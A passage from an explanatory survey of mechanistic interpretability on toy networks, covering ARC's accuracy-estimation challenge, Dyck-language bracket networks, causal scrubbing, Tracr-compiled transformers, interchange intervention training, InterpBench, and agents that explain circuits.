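Neuron 2 always holds the maximum of the numbers before the latest one, and other neurons build on this. Neuron 7 holds the maximum of all the numbers so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same difference but leaves the next-to-last number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. After 2, 5, 3, neuron 7 holds 5 − 3 = 2, while neuron 6, which leaves out the 5, holds 3 − 3 = 0. Leaving out the 5 lowered the maximum, so 5 is the largest number, and 3, the maximum of the rest, is the second-largest.

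This looks like the beginning of an algorithm that is unintuitive but easy to follow. ARC wrote it out in full as a handmade network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. However, the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained network cannot be a straightforward copy. ARC's description covers five of the trained network's neurons. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that do not simplify in the same way, and small errors in the approximations matter more as the neurons get more complex.

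### Two standards for an explanation

A researcher who wanted to match the network to a written algorithm might be fairly satisfied with this. The named variable, the maximum so far, has a known location and a derivation from the weights, and interchange interventions could test it. ARC doesn't count this as an explanation because it has not yet led to an estimate of the network's accuracy. The handmade leave-one-out network is wrong on about 1% of lists, while the trained network is wrong on 4.7%. An explanation in ARC's sense has to account for the trained network's mistakes, and nobody can deduce that network's 95.3% accuracy from a description of five neurons.

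The standard is also more lenient in one respect, since the estimate need not contain anything a person would recognise as a step. ARC ultimately wants an automatic procedure that produces estimates from weights. It calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". Such an estimate might disappoint someone who hopes to read the algorithm inside a network.

ARC wants it because of rare failures. ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Sampling is of little use for estimating the rate of a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy has the same weakness, because researchers compute it on a limited number of pairs and accept scores below 100%.

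In *AlgZoo*, ARC challenges other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically, with no more error than random sampling gives for the same amount of computation. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered versions of the network.

Readers replying to ARC's post had made partial progress by April 2026. One modelled four neurons with the running maximum and the running second-largest number, explaining 99% of the variance, but called this far from a complete explanation. Another described activations that spiral as the network reads the list, with the angle indicating a position. Someone then asked for an estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing these patterns from the weights, not just observing them. The reader replied with a way to break the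 computation into linear pieces, but no estimate followed. Nobody seems to have published a solution since.

ARC's own progress has been on a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers untrained MLPs, which are plain layered networks without attention or recurrence, with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input, and for wide networks it is considerably more efficient than sampling. In the accompanying post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much more difficult.

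Even for random weights the problem is only partly solved, because the method breaks down as networks get deeper. In June 2026, ARC announced a contest to improve on the method, run jointly with the competition platform AIcrowd. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is to find white-box methods, which use the weights, for trained networks, and calls this "remarkably hard". In August, the contestant jamesrahenry wrote in *Predicting a network without running* that running the network on random inputs and averaging was still the best approach in the contest's first phase.

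## Brackets, grammars and other artificial languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, called its grammar. Programming languages have such grammars, but nobody has written one that covers all of English. Researchers studying how networks handle language therefore often train a small network on an invented language with a few symbols and a short grammar.

As with modular addition, a program can produce any number of examples and label them all correctly. Unlike an addition table, the grammar also determines which parts of a string belong together. In `(()())`, the first bracket belongs with the last, although four others stand between them. A researcher can compute such facts for every position in every string and use them as candidate intermediate variables. For English sentences, someone has to label the structure, and linguists do not always agree on it.

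### Counting brackets and stacking them

The best-studied example is the Dyck language, the set of balanced bracket strings. It contains the empty string, every string (A)B where A and B are in the language, and nothing else. Dyck-k has k types of bracket, and the bounded version, Dyck-(k, m), also limits the nesting depth to m. The depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets.

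A counter is enough to check whether a string with one type of bracket is balanced. It starts at zero, goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero.

With several types, the algorithm also has to remember which brackets are open. It can use a stack, a list in which only the last item is accessible. Each opening bracket goes on the end of the list. Each closing bracket removes the last item, and the algorithm rejects the string if that item is of another type or if the list is already empty. The string is balanced if nothing is left at the end. On the string `({})`, the two algorithms go through these steps:

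| Bracket read | Counter | Stack |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` |
| `{` | 2 | `( {` |
| `}` | 1 | `(` |
| `)` | 0 | empty |

Both accept the string. On `({)}`, the counter goes through the same values and wrongly accepts, while the stack algorithm rejects because it finds `{` at the end of its list when it reads `)`. Separate counters for round and curly brackets would not help, since each would go up to 1 and back to zero. A network that is always right about strings with one type of bracket could be using either algorithm, but a counter alone cannot produce the same accuracy with two types.

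Transformers process all the brackets in a string in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, so neither algorithm suits them as it stands. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, describe a two-layer alternative that other researchers had written by hand. In the first layer, an attention head gives equal weight to every bracket so far, counting opening brackets as +1 and closing ones as −1. At position t, the average is

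(opening brackets − closing brackets) / t = depth / t.

The rest of the first layer converts this average into a separate code for each depth. A head in the second layer then finds the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. This is the bracket that would be on top of a stack, though the network doesn't keep one. After `({}`, for example, the average is 1/3 and the depth is 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is `(`, so the next closing bracket has to be `)`.

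### Testing a bracket classifier

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It was right on 99.99% of random strings. The researchers already had an informal explanation of the network and wanted a systematic way to test it. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting method.

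According to their explanation, the network uses a version of the counter algorithm that runs from right to left and replaces the count with a proportion. Let p(i) be the share of opening brackets among all the brackets from position i to the end. A string is balanced when it passes two tests:

- count test: p(1) = 1/2
- horizon test: p(i) ≤ 1/2 at every position i.

In `())(`, the proportions of opening brackets from right to left are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The string passes the count test because it has as many opening as closing brackets, but it fails the horizon test at the last bracket, which is never closed.

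The explanation also locates each step in the network. A head in the first layer computes the proportions by attending evenly to all later positions. The layers' other components turn the proportions into yes-or-no results. One head in the second layer and one in the third (the counting heads) pass on the result of the count test. The other head in the third layer (the horizon head) checks the horizon test at all positions.

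Causal scrubbing turns an explanation like this into a list of permitted swaps. If a head only passes on the result of the count test, then its output on one string should be as good as its output on any other string with the same result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference string and note whether it is balanced.
2. For each component in the explanation, draw a random string that agrees with the reference on the feature that the component supposedly computes. Each component gets its own string.
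3. For all the components that the explanation treats as irrelevant, draw a random string with no conditions.
4. Run the components on their separate strings, combine their outputs, and let the last step of the network classify the result.
5. Compare the classification with the correct answer for the reference string, and repeat with many other references.

Suppose the reference is `(())`, which passes both tests. A counting head might receive `())(`, which passes the count test but not the horizon test. The horizon head might receive `()))`, which passes the horizon test but has too many closing brackets. Neither string is balanced, but if the explanation is right, the network should still answer "balanced" when it combines the two outputs. When an explanation also covers how a component gets its information, the researchers repeat the draw for the earlier components, whose strings must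 then agree with the later component's string. Testing their most detailed explanation involved up to 51 different strings in one run.

Interchange interventions usually test whether the output changes as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the output correct. In the three-digit sum, it would replace the activations for 1 + 2 with those for 0 + 3, but never with those for 4 + 5. One of the researchers explained in a discussion below the post that swaps meant to change the output might push the network into states it never normally enters, and even a correct explanation could then fail the test. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish a location that stores the sum of two digits from one that stores both digits side by side, since both would pass. Geiger (2025) treats both methods as cases of causal abstraction.

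### How much the explanation recovered

The researchers measured the loss of the scrubbed network and put it on a scale between two reference points. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling its answers among the strings gave a loss of 4.30. The share recovered is

1 − (loss after scrubbing − 0.0003) / 4.30.

They began with a simple explanation, corrected it, and then added detail:

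| Explanation | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting heads do the count test, horizon head does the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Counting heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the counting heads relying on the first-layer head's proportion | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Horizon head checks each position separately | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
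| The same, with a corrected proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Detailed accounts of counting and horizon heads together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The first correction came from looking at individual strings. One counting head often pushed the output toward "unbalanced" on strings that had equal numbers of both brackets but started with a closing one. This check is redundant because such strings always fail the horizon test, but the network performs it. Adding the check to the explanation halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65.

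The researchers later corrected their description of the first-layer head, which also attends somewhat to brackets before the current position. They replaced p(i) with a weighted average of the proportions before and after that position. They proved that the new horizon test gives the same result as the old one for every string that passes the count test, so the algorithm as a whole still classifies every string correctly. Because the classifications are the same, only a test of the network's internals could reveal that its intermediate variable differed from the textbook version.

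The first explanation in the table reached 88% recovery even though it left out a check that the network performs. Features of bracket strings tend to be correlated, and Chan and colleagues warn that the method does not detect when a researcher mistakes one feature for another that is highly correlated with it. Large errors in an explanation can also lower recovery only slightly. When the researchers fed the counting heads the first-layer head's output on a random string, as if its proportion did not matter, recovery fell only from 88% to 84%.

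The choice of zero point also makes the figures look better. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a classifier that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. It would score 87% on the same scale, well above the 72% for the full explanation. The researchers later agreed that they should have included this comparison. The scrubbed network did classify 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The researchers expected that rescaling the network's overconfident answers would lower its loss considerably.

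The method can also be too harsh. Testing the horizon head position by position requires combining up to 40 independent draws, and a sign of imbalance in any one of them can make the head push the model towards classifying the string as unbalanced. On balanced strings, the loss rose to 3.61. In other experiments, the loss fell when the researchers made the explanation more specific, for reasons they considered unjustified. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever this changes the result most, so that leaving out an important mechanism would no longer improve the score.

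Causal scrubbing has also been applied to induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence it has seen before by favouring "B" after "A B … A". The usual simple account of these heads recovered 35% of a two-layer model's performance. Expanding the account, partly by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

One of the researchers wrote some months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that fool the network. Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, eventually concluded that researchers would not find very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models, and wished the team had never tried. Someone replying to his review pointed out that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on tiny models, and that the explanation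 of modular arithmetic had held up under it. Judging by the bracket results, the network probably uses the count and horizon tests, but nobody has explained exactly how it carries them out.

### When a good match misleads

Researchers often study an attention head by plotting which tokens it attends to. For brackets, the handwritten transformer algorithm predicts evenly spread attention in the first layer and a sharp focus on one opening bracket in the second. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks that solve bounded Dyck languages can have very different attention patterns. A network may therefore have learned the grammar even if its plots don't match the prediction, and researchers can't infer from a match in one network how others solve the task.

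Networks can also differ in ways that attention plots don't show. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, several copies of a two-layer transformer learned Dyck-3 from different starting points. Their activations differed by what looked like a random rotation. A single matrix, fitted to one batch of activations, translated most of the information from one network to another. The direction that represents depth in one network therefore can't be assumed to represent it in another. Rotating the activations and weights together leaves attention unchanged, so rotation can't explain the variety that Wen and colleagues found.

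McCann also compared the trained network with a handwritten design that needed three attention heads and 15 neurons. The network used all eight of its heads to varying degrees and all 256 neurons in each layer. One head clearly counted depth, and removing it did by far the most damage. Because a handwritten design reflects its author's choices rather than what the network learned, McCann replaced it with a simplified and annotated copy of the network's own weights. But the copy passed most of the planned tests automatically, as the preprint acknowledges. In the one demanding test, which compared the network's outputs with the exact answers, the discrepancy was 1.74 times the limit set beforehand.

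Friedman and colleagues tested simplified copies more thoroughly. They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. They scored the networks only on closing brackets, because the type of an opening bracket is random, and only on those at least ten positions from their partners.

Some test strings had the same structure as a training string but used different bracket types. For example, `({})()` and `{()}{}` both have the pattern open, open, close, close, open, close. Other test strings had new patterns or were nested more deeply than anything in training. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns and nearly perfect on new ones, but scored about 75% on the deeper strings.

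The networks' internals resembled the handwritten algorithm. The first layer attended broadly and gave opening and closing brackets opposite values, and the second layer focused on the most recent unmatched bracket. The networks also differed from the algorithm, for example by attending more to the start of the string and by encoding each bracket's position and type in their values, which counting does not require.

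To see such patterns, researchers usually reduce the activations to the few directions along which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues built and ran the simplified networks that these reductions imply. With only 4 of the 32 dimensions left in the second layer's attention, the simplified network gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, their predictions differed considerably. A version with 8 dimensions failed on many brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Friedman and colleagues had chosen the dimensions using strings no deeper than 10, so they may have discarded directions that the network needs at greater depths.

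Another simplification, which did not depend on any data, replaced the second layer's attention with a rule that gives all of it to the highest-scoring token. This version matched the original on every kind of string except the deeper ones, where it did slightly better. The original network sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still answered wrongly because the rest of its attention went to other tokens. A researcher relying on this simplification would have overestimated the original network on deeper strings, whereas the version with fewer dimensions would have led them to underestimate it.

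The same thing can happen to any explanation that researchers have checked only on inputs like the training data. If they want to use the algorithm to predict what a network will do in unfamiliar situations, they have to test it in some. An artificial language makes this easy, because the grammar also gives the correct answers for longer and more deeply nested strings.

### From brackets to program code

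Computer code contains nested brackets along with names, comments and habits of style, so it lies between Dyck strings and English. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks again matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The match was not visibly worse on Java functions with deeper nesting. The researchers suggest that other features of human-written code help a network predict the next bracket, so it does not have to rely on depth alone.

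The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, reduced agreement with the original on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. Simplification seems to harm predictions that follow an exact rule the most, perhaps because the network has to find one particular earlier character, whereas many nearby clues can suggest a space.

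Large models may use many separate mechanisms to balance brackets rather than a single algorithm. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examines why language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters still make mistakes with balanced brackets. Many heads and neurons independently promote an answer. Some are right on a wide range of inputs and others are unreliable, and the model makes a mistake when the unreliable ones outweigh the rest. Strengthening the reliable components substantially improved performance. An explanation based only on those components would describe a sound method but fail to predict the model's mistakes.

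In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to avoid this kind of tangle by training weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are forced to be zero so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They trained the models on Python code and studied them on small tasks they wrote, such as counting brackets to decide how many to close at the end of a nested list. For each task, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't need, and could then often trace the remaining connections one by one. Sparsity makes an algorithm easier to find, but it also makes the model less capable, and an ordinary model may do the same task differently.

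### Logic in English words

An artificial language can consist of English sentences. Geiger and colleagues compared BERT with an LSTM on pairs of English sentences generated from templates. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to determine whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every silly professor sells not every book" neither implies nor contradicts "every silly professor sells not every chair".

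The program that labels the sentence pairs is also the algorithm under test, and it has the form of a tree. At the bottom, it compares the words in matching positions, such as "book" and "chair". It then works out how the phrases containing them are related, taking each quantifier, negation and adjective into account, until it reaches the relation between the two whole sentences. Empty symbols fill the unused places in the template, so every sentence has the same length and every word has a counterpart.

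The dataset also prevents a network from succeeding by memory alone. In the hardest version, the training set is provably the smallest that would let a simple symbolic model solve the test perfectly. The LSTM got 99% of the training examples right but scored lower on the test than a model that ignores word order, which got 54%. BERT scored higher than even a network whose architecture copied the tree, which got 80%.

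To test for the algorithm inside BERT, Geiger and colleagues wrote simplified versions of the tree, each of which kept one intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object phrases, and computed everything else directly from the input. For each version, they searched the network for a location that behaved like the variable. In the example with the professor, they could copy activations into that location from a pair of sentences with identical objects. If the location stores the relation between the objects, the network should then treat "book" and "chair" as the same thing and answer that the premise implies the hypothesis.

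BERT matched part of the tree in this way, and the LSTM did not. This is good evidence that a general-purpose network can learn to use steps from an algorithm that logicians wrote down. But the researchers had trained both networks to predict the relation between every pair of matching phrases, not just between the sentences. BERT had the intermediate answers as training targets, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have learned to compute them otherwise.

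The negative result for the LSTM is harder to interpret. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers using these methods have to work out which alignments to test, and may miss structure if they test the wrong ones. The LSTM also failed the task, so there was little reason to expect it to contain the correct algorithm.

### Languages with more of language in them

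Researchers still use formal languages even though far more capable language models are available. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) study how many examples a model needs to learn a task. They write that tasks in ordinary text are "hard to delineate". A model that learns a new programming language from a few examples may be drawing on its knowledge of Python, and nobody can say exactly which sentences in a large collection count as practice for which task.

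They instead use finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states with known probabilities and emit a symbol at each step. One of their automata produces either strings of a's or strings with an odd number of b's. Making the second kind rarer gives a model fewer examples of it to learn from, but also changes the average length of the training strings. If the model then does badly, the cause could be either change or the difficulty of the task itself.

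To separate these causes, the researchers found a way to sample training sets that contain exactly the chosen number of examples without changing the automaton's probabilities. Ordinary sampling led to different conclusions than the controlled experiments, and in one setting the two showed opposite trends. The controlled experiments also confirmed that LSTMs learn the odd-number rule much better than transformers, whose performance levels off as the number of examples grows. All these experiments measure outputs, so they don't identify the algorithm inside a trained model, but they show why comparisons between tasks can mislead even when the grammar is exact.

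Other researchers try to make the artificial language richer. Desai, Guo and Sengamedu (2024), in *LoLaMeMe*, argue that earlier toy tasks involve few operations and mostly require a model to use what is in the prompt, while real language also draws on a large store of remembered facts. Their programs are short sequences of assignments, for example:

a = 2; b = 1; c = (a / b) + X; e = c * Y; print(e)

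The values of X and Y appear in the training data but not in the test prompt, so the model has to learn them during training. If X is 3 and Y is 4, the answer is 20. Variables can also have hidden types, which depend on the first letter of their names and change the result of a calculation. Some statements are irrelevant to the answer, and some tests mix two notations for the same operations.

These additions keep every answer exact, but they make the task much harder to learn. In the main memory test, a GPT-2 model trained from scratch answered correctly less than 1% of the time. Hyena, a design that uses convolutions instead of attention, reached 14%, and the best combination of the two reached 36%. Desai and colleagues compare the architectures' accuracy and do not test for an algorithm inside them. Because the scores are so low, the program that computes the correct answers would be a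 poor hypothesis about what the networks do.

Even the richer languages leave out much of what makes English difficult. A balanced bracket string has only one structure, while English sentences are often ambiguous. "Every baker does not eat bread" can mean that no baker eats bread or that not all of them do. A program that gives each pair of sentences a single label uses only one reading, so a network trained on its labels never has to work out which reading the speaker probably meant.

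World knowledge is missing too. The remembered values in LoLaMeMe are a modest substitute, because a researcher can list all of them and every calculation in which they matter, while no one can list all the facts that help a reader understand a newspaper. Desai and colleagues give the example "Albert is a famous physicist", which calls Albert Einstein to mind. "Albert Fermi is a famous physicist" might suggest Einstein or Enrico Fermi. But if the sentence continues "in the new book Everywhere Nowhere", Albert Fermi is probably a character, and what the reader remembers about real physicists may no longer apply.

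## Networks with a known algorithm built in

A grammar specifies the correct outputs, but researchers still have to guess which algorithm the network uses. If they want to test an interpretability method rather than a particular network, they can avoid guessing by building a known algorithm into the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Researchers can compile a program directly into a network's weights, or train an ordinary network under a constraint that makes it follow a chosen algorithm.

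### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. It starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions (counted from zero), and builds new ones in two ways.

An elementwise operation changes each entry independently of the others, for example by tripling [1, 2, 3] to get [3, 6, 9]. This corresponds to a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token's activations separately. The programmer moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate. Select compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, such as "at or before this one". Aggregate then averages the values at the marked positions. Together they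 correspond to an attention head, although a real head can give the positions unequal weights.

RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A programmer can therefore calculate from a program how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the calculated size on eight tasks, such as reversing or sorting a string. On seven of them, the best network was right more than 99.5% of the time, but the attention patterns clearly matched the program on only one. The sorting program needs two layers, yet networks with one layer sorted about as well, apparently by counting how often each token occurred. As in the number and bracket tasks, a trained network may use a different algorithm from the one somebody wrote. Weiss and colleagues also do not expect anyone to write a strong language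 model in RASP.

### From code to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer, without any training. Their main example, frac_prevs, computes for each position the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are "x". Weiss and colleagues had used the same function to check brackets, by way of the same average that the handwritten bracket network computes. The program has three lines:

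```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first builds a graph of which variables depend on which, and lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the input are limited. It then converts every operation into a feed-forward or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on, and reserves a separate part of the activations for each variable. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

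The compiled network has 14 activations per token. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first attention layer does nothing and is included only because the architecture must start with one. The first feed-forward layer works as a look-up table and writes a 1 into is_x wherever the token is "x". The second attention layer computes the fractions, and the last feed-forward layer does nothing.

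An attention head gives every position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the power of the score. Tracr gives marked positions a score of 100 and unmarked ones a score of 0, so the marked positions share practically all the weight equally. Every input also begins with a special start token, which has a score of 50 here and therefore matters only when no other position is marked. For the input "x a c x", the network computes:

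| Token | is_x | Values averaged by the head | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

### Why compiled weights are unlike learned ones

Anyone can follow this network by reading its activations, because each of the 14 has a label. This makes it useful for teaching but a rather easy test for an interpretability method. Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, and each variable keeps its own place in every layer, even in layers that don't use it. Trained networks use their activations more efficiently, and many researchers believe these networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap (superposition). RASP programs also produce one definite output, whereas components of a language model often just make certain tokens more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues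 therefore regard success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix to squeeze the activations into fewer dimensions and left the other weights unchanged. The training penalized any difference from the original network, both in the final output and after each layer. For frac_prevs, 6 dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. They found that a version with 8 dimensions had discarded the entries for "a", "b" and "c", which don't affect the answer.

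Compression worked less well on a sorting program. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled network (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The compiled network stores the position each token should move to as a row of yes-or-no entries, one for each possible position. The compressed network seems to have replaced this row with a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training could change only one matrix and penalized departures from the compiled network.

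### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, had already proposed interchange intervention training (IIT), which keeps the algorithm in place during training. The researcher decides in advance which part of the network should stand for which variable, and gradient descent changes the network to fit, whereas distributed alignment search leaves the network as it is and looks for an alignment. Each step of IIT makes an interchange intervention and adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's output under the same intervention.

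Their smallest example is another network that computes "p and q", again from 1s and 0s. One hidden neuron should stand for p and the other for q:

neuron 1 = 0.45p + 0.05q

neuron 2 = 0.05p + 0.5q.

The network outputs "true" if the sum of the two neurons is above 1, and it is right on all four inputs. If the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and the swap replaces neuron 1, then p and q are both true in the algorithm, so it outputs "true". The network's neurons sum to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. One training step raised the weights a little, lowered the threshold, and brought the accuracy to 100%. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training loss reaches zero on all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

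However, the rest of the network can still interfere. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one component and has two spare components. Suppose the main component outputs 3x + 2, one spare component adds x, and the other subtracts it. The network's output is always correct, and swapping the main component always has the predicted effect. But if x is 1 in the base and 4 in the source, swapping only the component that adds x changes the output from 5 to 8. IIT never makes that swap, so training does not discourage this arrangement.

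Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds the missing swap. Write L for a location that stands for the variable V, and U for a component that should have no role. As before, N is the network's output and A the algorithm's. The training objective penalizes three differences:

- interchange loss: between N(base, L ← source) and A(base, V ← source)
- strictness loss: between N(base, U ← source) and the correct output for the base
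- behaviour loss: between N(base), with no swap, and the correct output for the base.

The interchange loss makes the chosen components carry the right variables. The strictness loss makes the output independent of changes in the other components, although these can still contribute a constant. The behaviour loss keeps the network accurate when there is no intervention. Gupta and colleagues gave the interchange and behaviour losses a weight of 1. They varied the weight of the strictness loss by task, from 0.4 to the 10 that frac_prevs needed.

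The resulting collection, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. All but one follow programs compiled with Tracr, and the exception finds the indirect object of a sentence. The networks have up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, and Gupta and colleagues chose at random which heads would implement it. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until every swap on their validation data, inside or outside the circuit, had the intended result. In networks they trained with plain IIT for comparison, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output, while in the strict networks they had almost no effect. In frac_prevs, no such component changed more than 9% of outputs.

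### Comparing the weights

To find out whether these networks resemble naturally trained ones, Gupta and colleagues trained another transformer on frac_prevs using only the correct answers. They then compared the distribution of each network's weights with that of this transformer, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network, 0.16 for the strict network, and 0.12 for the network trained with plain IIT. Gupta and colleagues don't consider the difference between the last two meaningful.

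These figures show that the strict network doesn't have the many zero weights that are the most obvious peculiarity of compiled networks. They show little else, because the distribution of weights doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged. Shuffling all the weights in a network would destroy the algorithm but leave the distribution unchanged.

A second comparison used ACDC, an automatic method that goes through a network's connections from output to input and removes those with little effect. The researchers ablated everything ACDC rejected at many thresholds and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the results for strict networks correlated at 0.80 with those for naturally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. This is better evidence of realism, but it covers only one method and small networks that each do a single task.

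### Scoring methods against the known answer

ACDC is one of several methods for finding circuits automatically. Gupta and colleagues ran five of them on the 16 networks and measured how well each one ranked the connections in the true circuit above all others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5. ACDC did best overall. The table shows how likely it was to score higher than each of the other methods if one result for each is drawn at random, along with the p-value for the difference:

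| Method | How it chooses connections | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, by component | Learns which components to keep | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | Learns which connections to keep | 54% | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates all effects at once from gradients | 91% | 0.00006 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | Smooths the estimate over several gradients | 56% | 0.10 |

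Earlier researchers compared ACDC with subnetwork probing mainly on circuits found by hand, and saw no clear difference. The comparison was more decisive on networks with a known answer. But the ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. Small gradients could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on other networks, although the version with integrated gradients did well.

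The known circuits also did poorly on a common test of faithfulness, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average activation. On frac_prevs, none of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. About 84% stayed within 0.25 and 99% within 0.5, which are wide margins for a fraction between 0 and 1. A researcher using this test might well have rejected the correct circuit for frac_prevs. On the classification tasks, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%.

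Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many components at once can push a network into states it never normally enters. Their strictness loss had swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time. For the networks they added later, they swapped a random half of these components together, so that some couldn't learn to compensate for changes in others. They also acknowledge that setting single components outside the circuit to zero sometimes had a large effect, which may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true". Many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable, so the result is hard to interpret. The ground truth therefore depends somewhat on which interventions one accepts as fair, even though the algorithm was chosen in advance.

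### From finding components to explaining them

Finding a circuit does not show what each part does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, extend InterpBench to test explanations of each part's role. They use the original programs to label the roles of all 163 components in the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks. In frac_prevs, for example, the first feed-forward layer is an "indicator" and the working head in the second layer is an "aggregator".

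An agent based on a language model then received each circuit, along with a few inputs and outputs but not the program. The agent examined a component's activations, proposed a role for it, wrote and ran code for an intervention to test the proposal, and tried again if the result refuted it. Depending on which of four language models it used, the agent named 67% to 79% of the roles correctly. Always choosing the most common of the five roles would have scored 44%. The agent's free-form descriptions of the components earned 25% to 59% of the available points, and it identified the overall task in 25% to 83% of cases.

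The stronger language models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing those roles, because their plans were incomplete, their code didn't run, or they left proposals unresolved. Khan and colleagues excluded the networks for finding indirect objects because a language model may have memorized the published answer. The same concern applies to their trial on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, in which the best agent correctly explained 8 of 10 components of a circuit for adding three numbers.

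### Right outputs from a different mechanism

Researchers can also use a known algorithm to check methods that replace part of a network with something easier to read. For example, they can replace a layer with a transcoder, which they train to predict the layer's output from its input while keeping as few of its features active as possible. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, shows how such a substitute can produce the right outputs with a different algorithm from the layer's.

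The original layer takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. Two neurons per number are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. Because each number has its own pair of neurons, changing one input affects only the matching output. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists in which most entries could be zero, the transcoder learned almost exactly these features.

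He then made one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an additional feature, roughly

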